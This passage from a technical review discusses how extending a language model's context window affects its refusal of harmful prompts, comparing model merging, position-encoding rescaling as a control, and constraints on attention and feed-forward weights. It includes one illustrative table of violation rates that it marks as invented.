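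The finished model gave safe responses to 70.4 per cent of risky prompts, averaged over five categories, compared with 80.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't isolate the effect of merging, because it was followed by a final round of training, which Cohere credits with the biggest improvement in safe and helpful responses. All six versions started from a model with a long context window, so the merge combined separately trained skills and did not undo the changes made by extending the window.

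Ordinary fine-tuning provides more direct evidence about safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged only selected layers after training on mathematics or medical questions. After merging, Llama-3.1 trained on mathematics was less harmful than the original chat model and more accurate than without merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which merging reversed safety losses from fine-tuning. MagMax did worse in the continual-learning study, perhaps because it does not average the weights. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after fine-tuning, and keeps the larger one.

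The gains from merging may not last through further training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that averaging checkpoints from one long-document run improved long-input scores, but the advantage did not consistently persist after supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues averaged the last three checkpoints of the extension run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Such averaging smooths out noise but does not move the weights back towards those of an aligned model.

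*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a more targeted repair. It takes the direction linked to refusal in the aligned model's internal activations and builds it into the fine-tuned model's weights. The repair is proposed for models fine-tuned for a particular subject, not for models with extended context windows.

### Scaling positions without training

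A developer can lengthen the window without moving the weights at all, by rescaling the position encoding of the aligned model. This makes a useful control for safety tests. If refusals weaken while the weights stay the same, forgetting cannot be the cause. Comparing three versions on the same short prompts separates the effect of the encoding from that of the training:

| Version | Weights | Position encoding | Violation rate (invented) |
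|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Aligned | Old | 4% |
| Control | Aligned | New | 9% |
| Extended | Trained further | New | 12% |

In this example, the new encoding adds 5 points and the training adds 3. The 3 points are a net effect, because training on long documents may repair some of the disruption from the encoding while weakening refusals in other ways. If the control had stayed at 4 per cent, the training would have caused the whole increase.

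The control is less reliable for large extensions. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that training-free methods generally get worse beyond about four times the original training length. One reason, given in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), is that compressing the slow rotations shifts attention between distant tokens. Testing the control on harmless tasks too is therefore especially important.

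Some ways of rescaling positions do not affect short prompts. Self-Extend, the method in *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), keeps the normal positions for nearby tokens and groups distant ones together. The model processes a prompt that fits within the nearby range exactly as before, so its refusals on that prompt cannot change. The method preserved scores on short tasks in chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Self-Extend would be a poor control for a model extended with YaRN, though, because the control has to use the same encoding as the extended model.

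*AdaRoPE* (2026) describes a method between scaling and full training. It trains only the position settings, on as few as 100 samples. It extended models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and did better on long tasks than YaRN used without training. The other weights stayed frozen, so training could not overwrite them, but the new position settings could still change how attention works. Developers built all these methods to extend context, and published refusal rates for the resulting models are hard to find.

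A company that runs its own system can preserve safety on short prompts more simply by sending every prompt that fits the old window to the original model and using the extended model only for longer ones. Running both models takes extra memory, and it doesn't improve safety on long prompts.

### The problem of attention weights

Constraints may work less well for context extension than for ordinary fine-tuning, because extending the context may require changing the weights that the constraints restrict. To use a long document, a model has to find relevant tokens far away, and it does this through attention.

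Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show how much attention weights matter. They trained Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on sequences of 8,000 tokens, which lowered its RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 59.1 to 6.5. They then trained it on long sequences:

| Starting point | No long training | Attention weights only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after short training | 6.5 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
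| The same model merged with 15% of the original | 11.3 | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Without merging, training only the attention weights achieved 93 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights. Merging alone recovered little, but it gave the long-context training a better starting point. These models were regaining an ability that the original model already had, so extending a model's context for the first time might depend more on other weights. Runwal and colleagues focused on capabilities.

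Refusals seem to depend less on the attention weights than on the feed-forward weights, which process each token's information after attention has gathered it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, copying the feed-forward weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. A second pair showed the same pattern.

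A possible compromise, based on these results, is to train the attention weights freely and hold the feed-forward weights close to their aligned values. The *PRISM* scores suggest that this would lower RULER scores by only a few points. The evidence on refusals is weaker. Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models and small sets of prompts, which were chosen because only the safety-trained model refused them. They also tested which weights could transfer refusals, not which changes would destroy them.

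Freeing the attention weights may not be safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that disabling certain attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, made refusals less likely. In the theory paper's experiments, fine-tuning changed only attention weights, yet the loss on the original alignment data rose when the constraint was weak. Even if the feed-forward weights stay the same, changing attention changes the inputs they act on.

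Limiting how far the attention weights move could also make a model less safe on long inputs. In the LongGuard tests of safety classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that 5 per cent of the attention heads accounted for 28 to 52 per cent of the attention to unsafe passages. If chat models rely on similar heads, limiting changes to them could preserve refusals on short prompts but prevent the model from learning to detect a harmful passage 100,000 tokens back.

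A narrower constraint might avoid this. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that fewer than 5 per cent of attention heads retrieve information from long inputs, and that the same heads do so after continued pre-training extends the window. A developer could identify these heads in the aligned model, let them change during the extension and constrain the rest. Some of these heads may also support refusals, so the developer should first disable them and check whether the model still refuses short harmful prompts.
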